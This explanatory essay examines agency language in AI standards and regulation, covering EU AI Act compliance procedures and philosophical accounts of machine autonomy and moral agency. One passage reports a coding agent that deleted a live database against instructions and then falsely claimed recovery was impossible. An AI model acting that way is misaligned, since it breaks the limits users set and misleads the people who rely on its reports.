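# Agency language in AI standards and regulation, and whether it can be verified

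## What the texts are and how compliance is checked

In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission, the EU's executive, described artificial intelligence (AI) as systems that display intelligent behaviour by analysing their environment and "taking actions—with some degree of autonomy—to achieve specific goals". *Distribution of Forward-Looking Responsibility in the EU Process on AI Regulation* (Hedlund, 2022) adopts that description to study who in Europe has to do what about the risks of AI. Engineers' associations, international organisations and legislators also use such agency wording, meaning sentences in which a system is the subject and decides, judges, acts autonomously or follows moral norms. If a hospital or a court needs to know whether a particular system acts with some degree of autonomy, who could check? And who is responsible if people rely on a description that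 turns out to be false?

Loose wording may do little harm in a voluntary guideline, but in a law it can determine who has to do what and who pays a fine.

### The kinds of text

An ethics guideline is a statement of principles, without legal force, that a professional association, company, government or expert group publishes for others to adopt. Gornet (2025) analysed 436 such charters in *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* and concluded that their publishers also use them to communicate and to gain influence. The IEEE, a worldwide association of engineers, published the first edition of a prominent guideline, *Ethically Aligned Design*, in 2019. It is written for people who design, build and regulate "autonomous and intelligent systems", and it combines general principles, such as accountability and transparency, with advice on building human norms into machines. *Ethically Aligned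 Design* is not itself a technical standard, though the IEEE also publishes those, and some grew out of the same initiative.

A technical standard sets out requirements, methods or vocabulary agreed by a committee of experts, in enough detail, at least in theory, for a company to follow and an auditor to check. Using a standard is voluntary unless a contract or a law requires it. The most important standards bodies for AI in Europe are CEN and CENELEC, private organisations whose members are national standards institutes. Large multinational companies are over-represented in European standardisation, according to Gornet. Gornet also interviewed members of the joint CEN and CENELEC committee on AI and found that its academics and civil society experts struggled to find the time and money to take part.

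International recommendations address governments. UNESCO's General Conference adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021, on behalf of its 193 member states at the time. It is not a treaty, so states do not ratify it, and no court enforces it. Members are supposed to report on what they have done about it and to guide "AI actors", UNESCO's term for any person or organisation involved in some stage of an AI system's life cycle.

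An EU regulation, by contrast, is directly binding law in every member state. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, passed the AI Act in 2024, after the Commission had proposed it in 2021. The Act bans some practices outright, places heavy duties on those who supply or use "high-risk" systems, requires transparency about certain others, and leaves most other systems alone. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots.

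*Article 3*, as the European Commission publishes it, defines who carries these duties. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system under their authority, except for private, non-professional use. If a firm sells software for ranking job applications, the firm is the provider, an employer who buys the software is a deployer, and the applicant is neither. Importers and distributors have duties too, and all the duties fall on people or organisations rather than on the software.

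The expert group's guidelines influenced the Act, which leaves most operational questions to technical standards. Gornet argues that this leaves many value choices to the standards committees, whose members avoid the hard ones by keeping their drafts general. The resulting standards repeat the ethics charters and are too imprecise for a company to act on. This argument is partly a forecast, because Gornet last updated the thesis in March 2025, before the first AI Act standard existed.

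### How a provider shows that it complies

The Act takes its compliance procedures from product safety law, which also governs the CE mark on toys and lifts. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which Article 3 defines as the process of demonstrating whether the system fulfils the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2. These cover matters such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. If the system meets the requirements, the provider affixes the CE mark. Afterwards the provider must keep collecting information on the system's use, and a national market surveillance authority can intervene.

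The phrase "varying levels of autonomy" appears in the Act's definition of an AI system, not in its requirements. It helps determine whether the Act applies to a product, but a conformity assessment does not test the product against it.

Harmonised standards are meant to give providers something more concrete to work from than the Act's own language. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains that the Commission requests these standards, and European standardisation organisations led by CEN and CENELEC draft them. Once the EU's Official Journal has published the reference to a standard, a system that conforms to it has a presumption of conformity, which means the law assumes that the system meets the matching requirements. *Article 40*, as given on artificialintelligenceact.eu, limits this presumption "to the extent that those standards cover those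 requirements or obligations". A provider may prove compliance some other way, but that is harder, and Gornet describes standards of this type as often mandatory in practice.

So far, EN 18286 is the only harmonised standard under the AI Act. It became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The Commission asked for the high-risk standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, then by August 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both dates, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its author updated in October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* promotes EN 18286 as turning legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified". CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as covering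 the quality management system of an organisation that provides AI. An auditor can use it to establish whether a firm has procedures for, say, human oversight, and whether its staff follow them. How the firm's software behaves with a user is a separate question, and the other standards are still in development. Outsiders have trouble following that work, and on 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to make it more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

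Providers often assess their own compliance. An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. It can have a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as employment, education, law enforcement or access to essential services, or it can be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, under the laws in Annex I. Notified bodies are outside organisations that a national authority has designated to test, certify and inspect. In Annex III they currently have a role only for biometric systems, according to the recitals (the explanatory preamble) of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act this summer. The firm with the hiring software will therefore assess itself. For regulated products, the assessor depends on the product law, and some of those laws let a manufacturer rely on harmonised standards without using a notified body.

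The same amendment gave the Act a list of codes for the kinds of AI that a notified body may apply to assess. The codes are used to decide which bodies are competent to check which kinds. They cover expert systems, several types of machine learning and generative AI, and the last code covers "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". The list does not define "Agentic AI".

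### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish two kinds of checking. Verification means checking whether a system matches its specification, and validation means checking whether it serves its purpose in the setting where people will use it. The software engineer Barry Boehm phrased these as the questions "Are we building the product right?" and "Are we building the right product?"

Suppose the specification for the hiring software says that the program ranks every application, passes any score below a threshold to a human recruiter, and logs each step. A tester can verify all of this by feeding in a few thousand applications and inspecting the logs. Validation means finding out whether the high-ranked applicants can do the job at this employer, given the people who really apply. The program might pass every verification test and still fail validation, for instance because the specification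 rewarded unbroken employment and so gave low ranks to capable parents who had taken leave. If the specification also said "the system selects candidates ethically", the tester could not verify that requirement until somebody had decided what counts as ethical selection, how to measure it and how much deviation to tolerate.

The Act has terms close to both ideas. Conformity assessment resembles verification, with the legal requirements in the place of the specification. Validation has a looser counterpart in what Article 3 calls performance, a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. But the intended purpose is the use that the provider intends, as the provider specifies it in the instructions, the technical documentation and even the sales material. The provider therefore writes part of the yardstick, and a brochure promising a system that "makes its own decisions" could become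 evidence of what the system is for. (The Act's "validation data" are something else again: data for evaluating and tuning a model during development, as the term is usual in machine learning.)

### What applies in December 2026

Most of these compliance checks have no rules to apply to yet, because the amending regulation, commonly called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules shortly before most of them were due to apply. Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later. The dates below come from the Omnibus and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

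| Date | What applies from then on |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, the first prohibited practices, and the duty to promote AI literacy among staff |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties; enforcement begins |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that generates non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material; the duty to mark synthetic content, for generators already on the market before August 2026 |
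| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in the regulated products of Annex I (originally 2 August 2027) |

In early December 2026, the bans, the transparency duties and the rules for general-purpose models are in force. The Omnibus weakened the literacy duty, so providers and deployers must now support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure a sufficient level of it. The requirements that a conformity assessment would examine do not apply yet, and neither do the deployer's duties for high-risk systems.

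In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council cite late standards and the slow creation of national authorities as their reasons. Both affect who could check compliance. By the time of the Future of Privacy Forum overview, only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had notified the Commission of a final single point of contact for enforcement. Three more countries had sent provisional notifications.

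Even with the new dates, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers later units of the same type and model, as long as at least one unit was lawfully sold before the rules applied. If the hiring software first goes on sale in November 2027 and its design stays the same, the firm can keep selling it to private employers without ever assessing its conformity. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

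### The argument against agency wording

Critics of agency wording want more than better style. Their case has four premises.

1. The texts attribute agency to AI systems: they present the system as the one who decides, acts or follows norms.
2. This agency is of a kind that bears on responsibility. It amounts to more than running for a while without human intervention.
3. No available procedure verifies that a system has it.
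4. Attributing it to the system moves responsibility away from the people and companies who develop the system.

The critics conclude that testable requirements should replace agency language. A testable requirement states who must show what, under which conditions, by which measure and within which limit. For example, "the system acts fairly" would become something like "the provider shows, on this set of applications, that selection rates for men and women differ by no more than this amount".

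Each premise needs different evidence. Anyone can test whether the texts attribute agency by reading them closely, including the clauses that withdraw what a neighbouring clause has granted. Whether that agency matters for responsibility is partly a philosophical question. Hedlund, for example, holds that whoever bears responsibility for future outcomes must be a moral agent, which means being aware of the moral nature of an action, able to make moral judgements and free enough to act on them. A thermostat can run unattended all winter without meeting any of these conditions. The premise about verification depends on what testers and auditors can do. Showing that wording shifts responsibility requires evidence of whom people blame after reading a description, and whom courts and regulators then pursue.

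Some of the premises can also be true when others are false. An attribution of agency might be impossible to verify but harmless, because every reader takes it as shorthand and the law names the provider anyway. It might also be easy to verify, if it means only that the system runs unattended, and still lead the public to blame the machine. The premise about verification alone gives a reason to keep such phrases out of binding requirements, since an assessor could not check them. The larger complaint, that the wording lets developers avoid responsibility, also needs the fourth premise.

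The list also assumes that somebody can write the replacement. Gornet's work gives some reason for caution about this. Standards committees have found it difficult to derive technical requirements from ideas such as fairness, because choosing a number for a standard means settling a moral disagreement that the ethics charter had left open. In the hiring example, someone has to choose and defend the permitted difference in selection rates.

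## What agency, autonomy and decision mean

A bank that turns down a loan might tell the applicant that "the system decided". This might mean only that a program produced a low score. It might also mean that the program caused the refusal, chose refusal as the best way to reach some goal, is to blame if the refusal was unfair, or should be sued instead of the bank. These are all claims about agency, and evidence that settles one may be irrelevant to the others.

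### Five senses of agency

In grammar, the agent is whoever or whatever a sentence presents as doing something. English uses the same form for the boy in "the boy threw the rock" and "the boy fell", although falling is hardly something the boy did. *Agents without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) notes that some languages mark the two differently, and that in Samoan these markings can offer clues about whom speakers regard as an agent. In English, "the model selected a candidate" has the same grammar as "the manager selected a candidate", so the grammar does not show how much agency the writer meant to attribute to the model.

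"Agent" can also simply mean a cause. The sociologist Bruno Latour treated anything that makes a difference as an actor, including hammers and door closers. But an outcome usually has several causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) recounts the case of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up on accident reports all played a part. The machine was certainly one of the causes, and showing this doesn't require a theory of machine minds.

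In computer science, an agent is usually a system that selects actions towards an objective, but some definitions are stricter than others. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook defines an agent as anything one can view as sensing its environment and acting on it. In 1997, Stan Franklin and Art Graesser required a system to act over time "in pursuit of its own agenda". A thermostat meets the textbook's definition, but it is doubtful that it has its own agenda, since the owner sets the temperature.

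The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit define an agent more exactly, as something with states that represent how things are, states that specify how it requires things to be, and the capacity to intervene when the two don't match. *Beyond Personhood* (Dai, 2024) applies this definition to AI. One of its examples is a robot arm controlled by a vision-language model. The model's weights and the camera images represent the kitchen, the instruction "move the bowl to the sink" specifies the goal, and the arm can pick up the bowl.

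A moral agent can understand moral reasons and act on them, and others can hold it responsible for what it does. List and Pettit set three conditions for this, which resemble Hedlund's. The agent must face a choice between good and bad, be able to judge the options, and have enough control to choose between them. Technical agency requires much less. A two-year-old pursues objectives, for example, but people don't hold a child that young responsible as they would an adult.

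A legal person is anyone or anything the law treats as having rights and duties, able to own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Lawmakers grant this status for practical purposes, and it does not depend on moral understanding. A newborn baby is a legal person and can inherit a house, and a company is also a legal person. Timaite and Castelle agree with legal scholars who consider full legal personality for AI systems unlikely in the near future.

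### Two meanings of autonomy

Moral philosophers who follow Kant use "autonomy" for a rational agent's capacity to give itself moral law, which means acting on principles it has reflectively endorsed. Engineers use the word for a system that carries out operations without a prompt at each step. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that confusing these meanings can make a system's "autonomous behaviour" sound like a complete explanation of a failure, even though people chose the system's objectives, training and permissions. The engineers' meaning needs its own name, operational autonomy, which means running in stated conditions without human intervention at each step.

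Either kind of autonomy can exist without the other. A trainee surgeon whose supervisor approves every cut has almost no operational autonomy, but can still judge that an operation is wrong and refuse to take part. A dishwasher that runs unattended for two hours has operational autonomy but no principles.

Evidence of operational autonomy is not evidence of Kantian autonomy. If a car crossed a continent without human help, its passengers would not learn whether it had endorsed any principle. That point is enough for someone reading a standard. Medsker and Virmani make a stronger claim than they need when they call confusing the two a category mistake, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's term for attributing to something a property it could not possibly have, such as weight to a number. They also write that no current AI system has Kantian autonomy, which seems to leave room for a future one, and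 adult humans have both kinds.

Even AI researchers have not agreed on what "autonomy" means. Timaite and Castelle compare six definitions of agents and autonomy from the 1990s. Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings defined autonomous agents as operating without direct intervention by humans or others and having some control over their own actions and internal state. Russell and Norvig expected a truly autonomous agent to succeed in a wide variety of environments, given enough time to adapt. The roboticist Tim Smithers thought autonomy required self-steering behaviour that originates in the system and that an observer cannot predict. He complained that his colleagues used the word so loosely that autonomous systems were hard to tell apart from merely self-regulating ones.

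These definitions differ on where a system's goals have to come from. Russell and Norvig could call a delivery robot autonomous even though a warehouse manager sets its destinations, but Smithers might not. If a regulation uses "autonomous" without defining it, an assessor has to pick one of these meanings before testing.

### Two meanings of decision

Programmers often use "decision" to mean a program's output, such as the "reject" that a bank's classifier returns after comparing a loan applicant's score with a threshold. In law and public administration, a decision is an act by which somebody with the authority to do so changes another person's legal position, as when a benefits office refuses a claim or a court imposes a sentence. An output has no such effect by itself, so a classifier that returns "reject" during a test run has not refused anyone a loan.

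Judges in several US states have used risk assessment tools when deciding on sentencing and parole. The tools produce a risk score, which the judge considers when deciding the sentence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a 2016 investigation indicated that judges did not fully understand how one such tool calculated its scores, partly because the algorithm was proprietary. A person can therefore have the formal power to decide while relying on a score they cannot assess.

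Sometimes a program's output and a legal act happen together. In a number of countries, computer systems do much of the work of issuing decisions about student loans, social benefits, speeding fines and tax returns, and a driver may receive a fine that no official has looked at. The fine still binds the driver because the law gives a public authority, not the program, the power to impose it. In the same encyclopedia entry, Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis write that human judgement has moved from "street-level" officials to the managers and computer experts who convert policy into algorithms. These people settle how the rules will apply before any particular driver has broken the speed limit, often without meeting anyone the rules affect.

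"AI makes the decision" can therefore accurately describe where an output comes from but mislead readers about who acts. If the employer in the earlier example of hiring software removed the human recruiter and let the program send rejection letters, the employer would still be rejecting the applicants.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

Some texts go beyond autonomy and decisions and describe machines as ethical. The philosopher James Moor proposed a classification of such machines in 2006 that people still use. Moor (2009), in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, describes the classes as follows:

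- An ethical-impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch qualifies if it helps its owner to be on time.
- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, typically for safety or security. Cash machines that check the balance before paying out are an example, and so are cockpit alarms that warn pilots when they are near the ground.
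- An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict.
- A full ethical agent makes ethical judgements and can often justify them, and it also has consciousness, free will and intentionality, meaning mental states that are about something. Normal adult humans are the main example.

The word "agent" changes meaning within this list. A watch is an agent only in the sense that it causes something, whereas a full ethical agent is a moral agent in the ordinary sense. Someone who reads that a product is "an ethical agent" therefore can't tell from the label alone which sense is meant.

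Moor recommended that researchers aim for explicit ethical agents, machines that act "from" ethics and not merely in accordance with it. These machines would not need to be conscious. Moor argued that a chess program plays well without consciousness because it receives the right information and processes it well, and that ethics might work the same way. But in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), Moor allows that an explicit agent may only "act as if it had" general principles, and that its difference from an implicit agent may sometimes be a matter of degree. An assessor could not say how many safety rules would make a hospital robot an explicit agent rather than an implicit one.

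In *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, Czyszczoń (2025) places most current applications, from driverless cars to content filters, in the implicit class, because their developers build in safety constraints and the systems do not reason about values. Language models are harder to place. They discuss ethical problems on almost any subject and give reasons for their answers, and Moor thought that a robot's justifications would be the best evidence of its ethical competence. In one study that Dai discusses, GPT-4 scored in the range of graduate students on a test of moral development made for people. But a model can easily be made to produce an explanation after it has answered. A justification is good evidence only if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and Timaite and Castelle doubt that it does.

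Moor's classification does not shift blame to machines. If an explicit ethical robot malfunctioned, Moor suggested, people could hold it "causally responsible" and repair it, which is how they already treat other faulty machines.

### Floridi and Sanders's functional account

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argue that a machine can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. Their argument starts from the "level of abstraction", their term for the set of features an observer chooses to look at. A mechanic and an insurer can record different things about the same car and both be correct. Whether something is an agent likewise depends on the level at which one describes it.

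Floridi and Sanders look for three properties at a given level of abstraction. A system is interactive if it and its environment act on each other. It is autonomous if it can change its state without a direct stimulus. It is adaptable if its experience can change the rules by which it changes state. A system with all three is an agent, and it is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil.

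Floridi and Sanders imagine two entities, H and W, looking after a hospital patient. Both respond to the patient's condition, act without waiting for orders and revise their procedures as they learn from experience. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is human and the other artificial, but an observer who sees only this behaviour cannot tell which is which. Floridi and Sanders conclude that both are moral agents.

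In another of their examples, whether a machine is an agent depends on what the observer can see. Menace is a machine that Donald Michie built out of matchboxes and coloured beads to play noughts and crosses. Each of about 300 board positions has its own box, and the beads inside stand for possible moves. The operator chooses a move by drawing a bead at random. After a defeat, the operator removes the beads for the moves Menace played, and after a draw or a win adds more of them, so losing moves gradually disappear. Someone who only watches a long series of games sees Menace change how it plays, so at that level it is adaptable and therefore an agent. But looking inside the boxes reveals a fixed procedure for adding and removing beads, and at that level Menace does not adapt and is not an agent.

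This complicates regulation, because the users of commercial software usually cannot inspect its code, but its provider can. The same product could therefore be an agent at the user's level of abstraction and an ordinary mechanism at the provider's, even though the provider is best placed to correct it. Floridi and Sanders expect people to choose a level that suits the purpose of the analysis. For allocating duties, the provider's level seems the better choice, but the product may well not count as an agent at that level.

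Floridi and Sanders also separate accountability from responsibility. They compare artificial agents to dogs. A search-and-rescue dog can be the source of a morally good action, and its owner can correct it when it misbehaves, but people do not generally hold dogs morally responsible. In the same way, people can modify or delete a program that causes harm. They think one advantage of this separation is that "we are less likely to assign responsibility at any cost" when no responsible human is easy to find.

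Critics see this advantage as a problem. The main objection, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, comes from the philosopher Deborah Johnson, who argues that computers have no intentions of their own and that their behaviour remains tied to the intentions of the people who design and use them. Software does nothing until somebody has built it, installed it and given it a task. If people treat it as an independent moral agent, they stop looking at those who shaped it, and nobody has settled who must deal with a malfunction or make amends to the victims. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses Floridi and Sanders's own levels of abstraction to ask whether a program that rewrites itself could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. Menace suggests a reason to doubt this, since Michie chose the rule by which it learned its winning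 moves, even though he did not choose the moves themselves.

Johnson objects to how people will use the idea, which does not refute the definition. A machine could be a moral agent in Floridi and Sanders's sense while its developers remained fully responsible for the harm it did. But readers outside philosophy tend to assume that they can blame a moral agent. A standard that used the term without the definition would lead them to conclude that the machine can be blamed, which Floridi and Sanders reject.

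### Agency as a relation between people

Timaite and Castelle think it is a mistake to search for the right list of properties. They say that people attribute agency to one another, and to some other things, when they treat them as answerable for what they do, and that one could not find agency by inspecting a system. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote in 2001 that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured".

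Timaite and Castelle take two dimensions of agency, flexibility and accountability, from the linguistic anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman. Flexibility means controlling one's behaviour, composing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react. Accountability means that others praise or blame the behaviour, and that the agent has entitlements and obligations. All six definitions from the 1990s include control and composition. Only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, includes anticipation or obligation, and none includes praise, blame or entitlement. If Timaite and Castelle are right, most AI researchers of the time left part of agency out of their definitions of an agent.

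One of their examples is California, which has both granted driverless cars permission to operate within limits and taken it away. In the relational sense, a car's agency can end when the state withdraws the permit, even if its software has not changed. They also ask whether the user of an AI agent would accept a gift from it and feel obliged to give something back. If the question sounds absurd, they argue, people do not yet treat the software as an agent in the full social sense.

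The relational view explains why two people can watch the same chatbot and disagree about whether it is an agent. It also means that an assessor would have to look for evidence in how people, courts and insurers treat the system. But if agency depends on what people attribute, it is hard to say that they have attributed it wrongly, and a law that treated programs as answerable might help create the agency it presupposed. Timaite and Castelle partly accept this, predicting that AI agency will become coherent only once people or the law consistently hold such systems accountable. They also warn that companies could use legal personality for AI to escape liability, a practice known as "agency washing".

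But they go too far when they call all talk of "increasing" agency nonsensical. Some systems complete more steps without help than others, regardless of how anyone views them, and an engineer who means only this is making a testable claim.

### Whose purposes?

Dai keeps the idea that agency belongs to an individual but distinguishes two versions of it. On the mechanistic view, which Dai finds implicit in much AI research, an agent is anything that can take in information and act on it. On the volitional view, which Dai takes from the philosopher Charles Taylor, an agent also weighs its own motives and considers what kind of person it would become by acting on them. For example, someone may refuse to do something cowardly because they want to be courageous.

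Taylor adds that a real agent has purposes of its own. A computer's purpose is derivative, because it depends on what people use the computer for. A computer may be "calculating the payroll", but if somebody else ran exactly the same program to calculate pi, it would be calculating pi. Dai applies this to Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges its own answers against a written list of principles during training. Even if such judging resembles moral reflection, the model is using principles that people wrote.

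On the mechanistic view a language model may well be an agent, but Dai argues that it still fails List and Pettit's conditions for responsibility, mainly the one about control. A model that generates the sentence "action A is better than action B" has not done A by generating it. This argument dates from April 2024 and fits a chatbot better than a model with access to tools. A coding agent with permission to change a database has some control over whether records are deleted. Dai's other argument applies more easily to such agents. Holding someone responsible requires being able to respond, for example by imposing a penalty, and it is unclear what would count as penalising a model, since retraining it is closer to a repair.

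The volitional view also has a difficulty, because Dai assumes that AI has no intrinsic desires but later concedes that nobody can empirically confirm or refute this. Both statements may be true, but the concession weakens the assumption. The concession also means that a standard should not attribute purposes of their own to AI systems, since no assessor could check whether they have them.

### Five cases

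The table applies these distinctions to five cases. It omits the grammatical sense because all five can be the subject of "decides" in English. The moral agency entries use the ordinary meaning, which includes responsibility, rather than Floridi and Sanders's.

| Case | Operational autonomy | Cause of an outcome | Technical agent | Moral agent | Legal person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | Only on broad definitions | No | No |
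| Credit score | Yes, in calculating the score | Yes, if a lender relies on it | No | No | No |
| Driverless car | Yes, within its operating limits | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Language-model agent with tools | Yes, within its permissions | Yes | Yes | No, on most accounts | No |
| Company | No, people act for it | Yes | Yes, on List and Pettit's definition | Disputed | Yes |

Definitions of technical agency already conflict over the thermostat. It registers the temperature, has a setting, and switches on the heating when the two differ, which seems to be all that List and Pettit ask for. For Floridi and Sanders an ordinary thermostat is interactive but neither autonomous nor adaptable, so it is not an agent. (The table says that it has operational autonomy because it needs nobody to switch it on and off. Their criterion is stricter, since it requires a change of state without a stimulus.)

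A credit-scoring program produces a number but does not select an action. The lender's policy determines whether that number leads to a refusal. The program can still affect someone's life far more than a thermostat, which does select actions, so technical agency is a poor guide to how much harm a system can do.

A driverless car is a technical agent on any of these definitions because it steers and brakes to reach a destination. It may also face choices with moral consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a car that must choose between braking for a dog and avoiding the risk of injuring the driver behind. Facing such a choice does not establish that the car understands why it matters morally.

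Medsker and Virmani describe a real case from 2025 involving a language-model agent. Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit and had told it not to touch live data. On the ninth day, the agent deleted a database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. When Lemkin asked whether the data could be recovered, the agent answered that a rollback would not work, but he then recovered the data by hand. The agent caused the loss, and it was selecting actions towards some objective. Medsker and Virmani write that it "lied", although they warn against attributing moral agency to machines. The answer was false, but lying also requires an intention to deceive, which a false answer alone does not prove.

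Such an agent is not a legal person either. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot on its website was a separate legal entity.

A company can act only through people, or through machines that people have set up, yet it can own buildings, sign contracts and, in some countries, commit crimes. Whether it can be a moral agent is disputed, and the law fines companies without settling the question. Floridi and Sanders allow that organisations can play the role of moral agents, while others hold that only the people inside them can.

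### From operational autonomy to moral agency

Agency wording is often based on the argument that a system is autonomous because it works without human intervention, that it makes its own decisions because it is autonomous, and that it is responsible for those decisions because it makes them.

The argument seems to work only because its words change meaning. "Autonomous" first describes how the system runs, then implies that it follows its own principles. "Decisions" first means outputs, then acts that somebody must answer for. If the meanings stay fixed, the conclusion does not follow, as the example of the unattended thermostat shows.

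One could repair the argument by adding the premise that any system which selects actions unaided also understands moral reasons and can act on them. Even philosophers who are willing to call machines moral agents do not assume this. Floridi and Sanders require adaptability and morally significant effects as well as autonomy, and even then they do not hold the machine responsible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Sullins thinks that robots can be moral agents, but only if they also appear to act intentionally and to understand the duties of a role such as nursing.

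None of this rules out an autonomous system being a moral agent. But anyone who claims that a system is one must offer evidence that it has moral understanding and control, which a record of how long it ran without human help does not provide.

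## What the IEEE and UNESCO texts say

If the IEEE or UNESCO claimed that AI systems are moral agents, it would need to give evidence that those systems have moral understanding and control. It is not obvious whether either organization makes this claim, because agency wording takes several forms. "Systems often make decisions" is a factual claim. "Systems must follow the community's norms" is a requirement, which does not assert that any system can comply, although it would be pointless if none ever could. A phrase such as "the ethical decisions that systems will make" assumes that systems will make such decisions.

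The IEEE's guideline uses all of these forms, though it also has a chapter that warns against them. UNESCO's text describes systems as playing a part in decision-making, but it attributes nothing moral to them and repeatedly assigns responsibility to people.

### One guideline, several committees

IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* fills about 290 pages, and separate committees of volunteers wrote most of its eleven chapters. According to a notice at the front, the views are the contributors' own and not necessarily IEEE policy. This matters when quoting the guideline, because two of the committees disagree about what machines can do. The cognitive scientist Bertram Malle and the computer scientist Francesca Rossi co-chaired the committee for "Embedding Values into Autonomous and Intelligent Systems" (pages 169 to 197). Its members included John Sullins, the philosopher who thinks some robots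 could be moral agents. Jared Bielby, who chairs the International Center for Information Ethics, led the committee for "Classical Ethics in A/IS" (pages 36 to 67).

The IEEE prefers the term "autonomous and intelligent systems" (A/IS) to "AI", which an endnote on page 16 calls vague. But the term seems to imply that every system is autonomous, even a diagnosis program that only returns a probability to a doctor. On page 3 the IEEE describes such systems as designed to reduce the need for human intervention, which is only operational autonomy.

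### Machines that follow norms

The Embedding Values committee starts from the idea that machines will take part in human communities. If they do, it writes on page 171, "those agents will be expected to follow the community's social and moral norms". The committee starts calling the machines agents mid-sentence, without arguing for the change. The executive summary has a more cautious version on page 6, which calls them "quasi-autonomous agents". Both versions describe what people will expect, which does not show what a machine can do.

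On page 169, the committee says it is hard to envision systems whose internal structures correspond to values such as security or fairness, so it proposes embedding norms instead. People's behaviour reveals their norms, and an engineer can write a norm down as an instruction to act in a certain way in a certain context. One of the committee's examples is not standing too close to people, which requires someone to find out what distance counts as too close. If the residents of a nursing home want a robot to stay a metre away, "follows a norm" can mean simply that it does. A tester can check this with a tape measure, without determining whether the robot understands why people dislike crowding.

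The committee often means more than this. Norms change, and researchers will miss some at the start, so page 173 lists the capacities a system needs to keep up. The system should compare people's behaviour with what its current norms would predict, ask the community for guidance when it is too uncertain, take instruction from people who bring it into a new setting, and respond to feedback after violating a norm. It may also propose new norms, which a panel of people would accept or reject.

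Norms also conflict. When no available action satisfies all of them, systems "cannot simply stop in their tracks", the committee writes on page 174, so they need priorities. For example, a ban on harming people would usually outrank a norm against lying, and the community's norms would outrank a single user's preferences. If a racist user wanted a system to use derogatory language about some group, the system would "have to resist such demands". People will also expect systems to explain their decisions, as people do to each other. A system that detects a conflict should also consult representatives of the community, such as randomly sampled members or elected officials. A designer could do this, but the committee does not explain how a system would.

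The most direct wording is on page 178, where the committee calls for transparency about "the ethical decisions that A/IS will make in human-machine interactions". Later pages refer to "an ethical reasoning system" and "an ethical A/IS". On page 179 the committee compares a system that learns norms to a child who slowly learns which behaviour is acceptable. It adds that children, unlike current systems, can feel pain and empathise, and it settles for systems that detect other people's pain and take it into account. The committee is describing a research programme more than any product on sale. It insists that experimental systems be tested before anyone deploys them outside the laboratory, and its reading list includes a sceptical article about whether anyone can give machines morality at all.

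Some of the research describes concrete designs. In a "top-down" design, programmers write norms as explicit rules, and the program checks each plan or action against them, which comes close to Moor's explicit ethical agent. A "bottom-up" design learns from experience which behaviour people accept. A hybrid might let a learning component propose an action and have a rule-based "gateway" check it first. One could also describe the gateway as a program that blocks any action on a list, and a tester could check it just as well from that description.

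### "The system or its designer"

In several places the committee doesn't specify whether the system or its designers have to act. On page 173, "A/IS or the designers of A/IS" must be good at spotting and adding new norms, and "the system or its designer" should consult users about the changes. Under the formal recommendation on page 174, systems "or their designers" must be able to amend the norms.

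Adding the norm is ordinary software maintenance if the designer does it, but if the system does it, a product is changing its own rules after sale, which is a larger claim about the product and a larger risk. The committee warns that letting a system learn norms without public or expert review has harmful consequences. An auditor would need to know which option the manufacturer had chosen. Because of the "or", a firm whose care robot still followed outdated norms could answer that its designers had left the updating to the robot.

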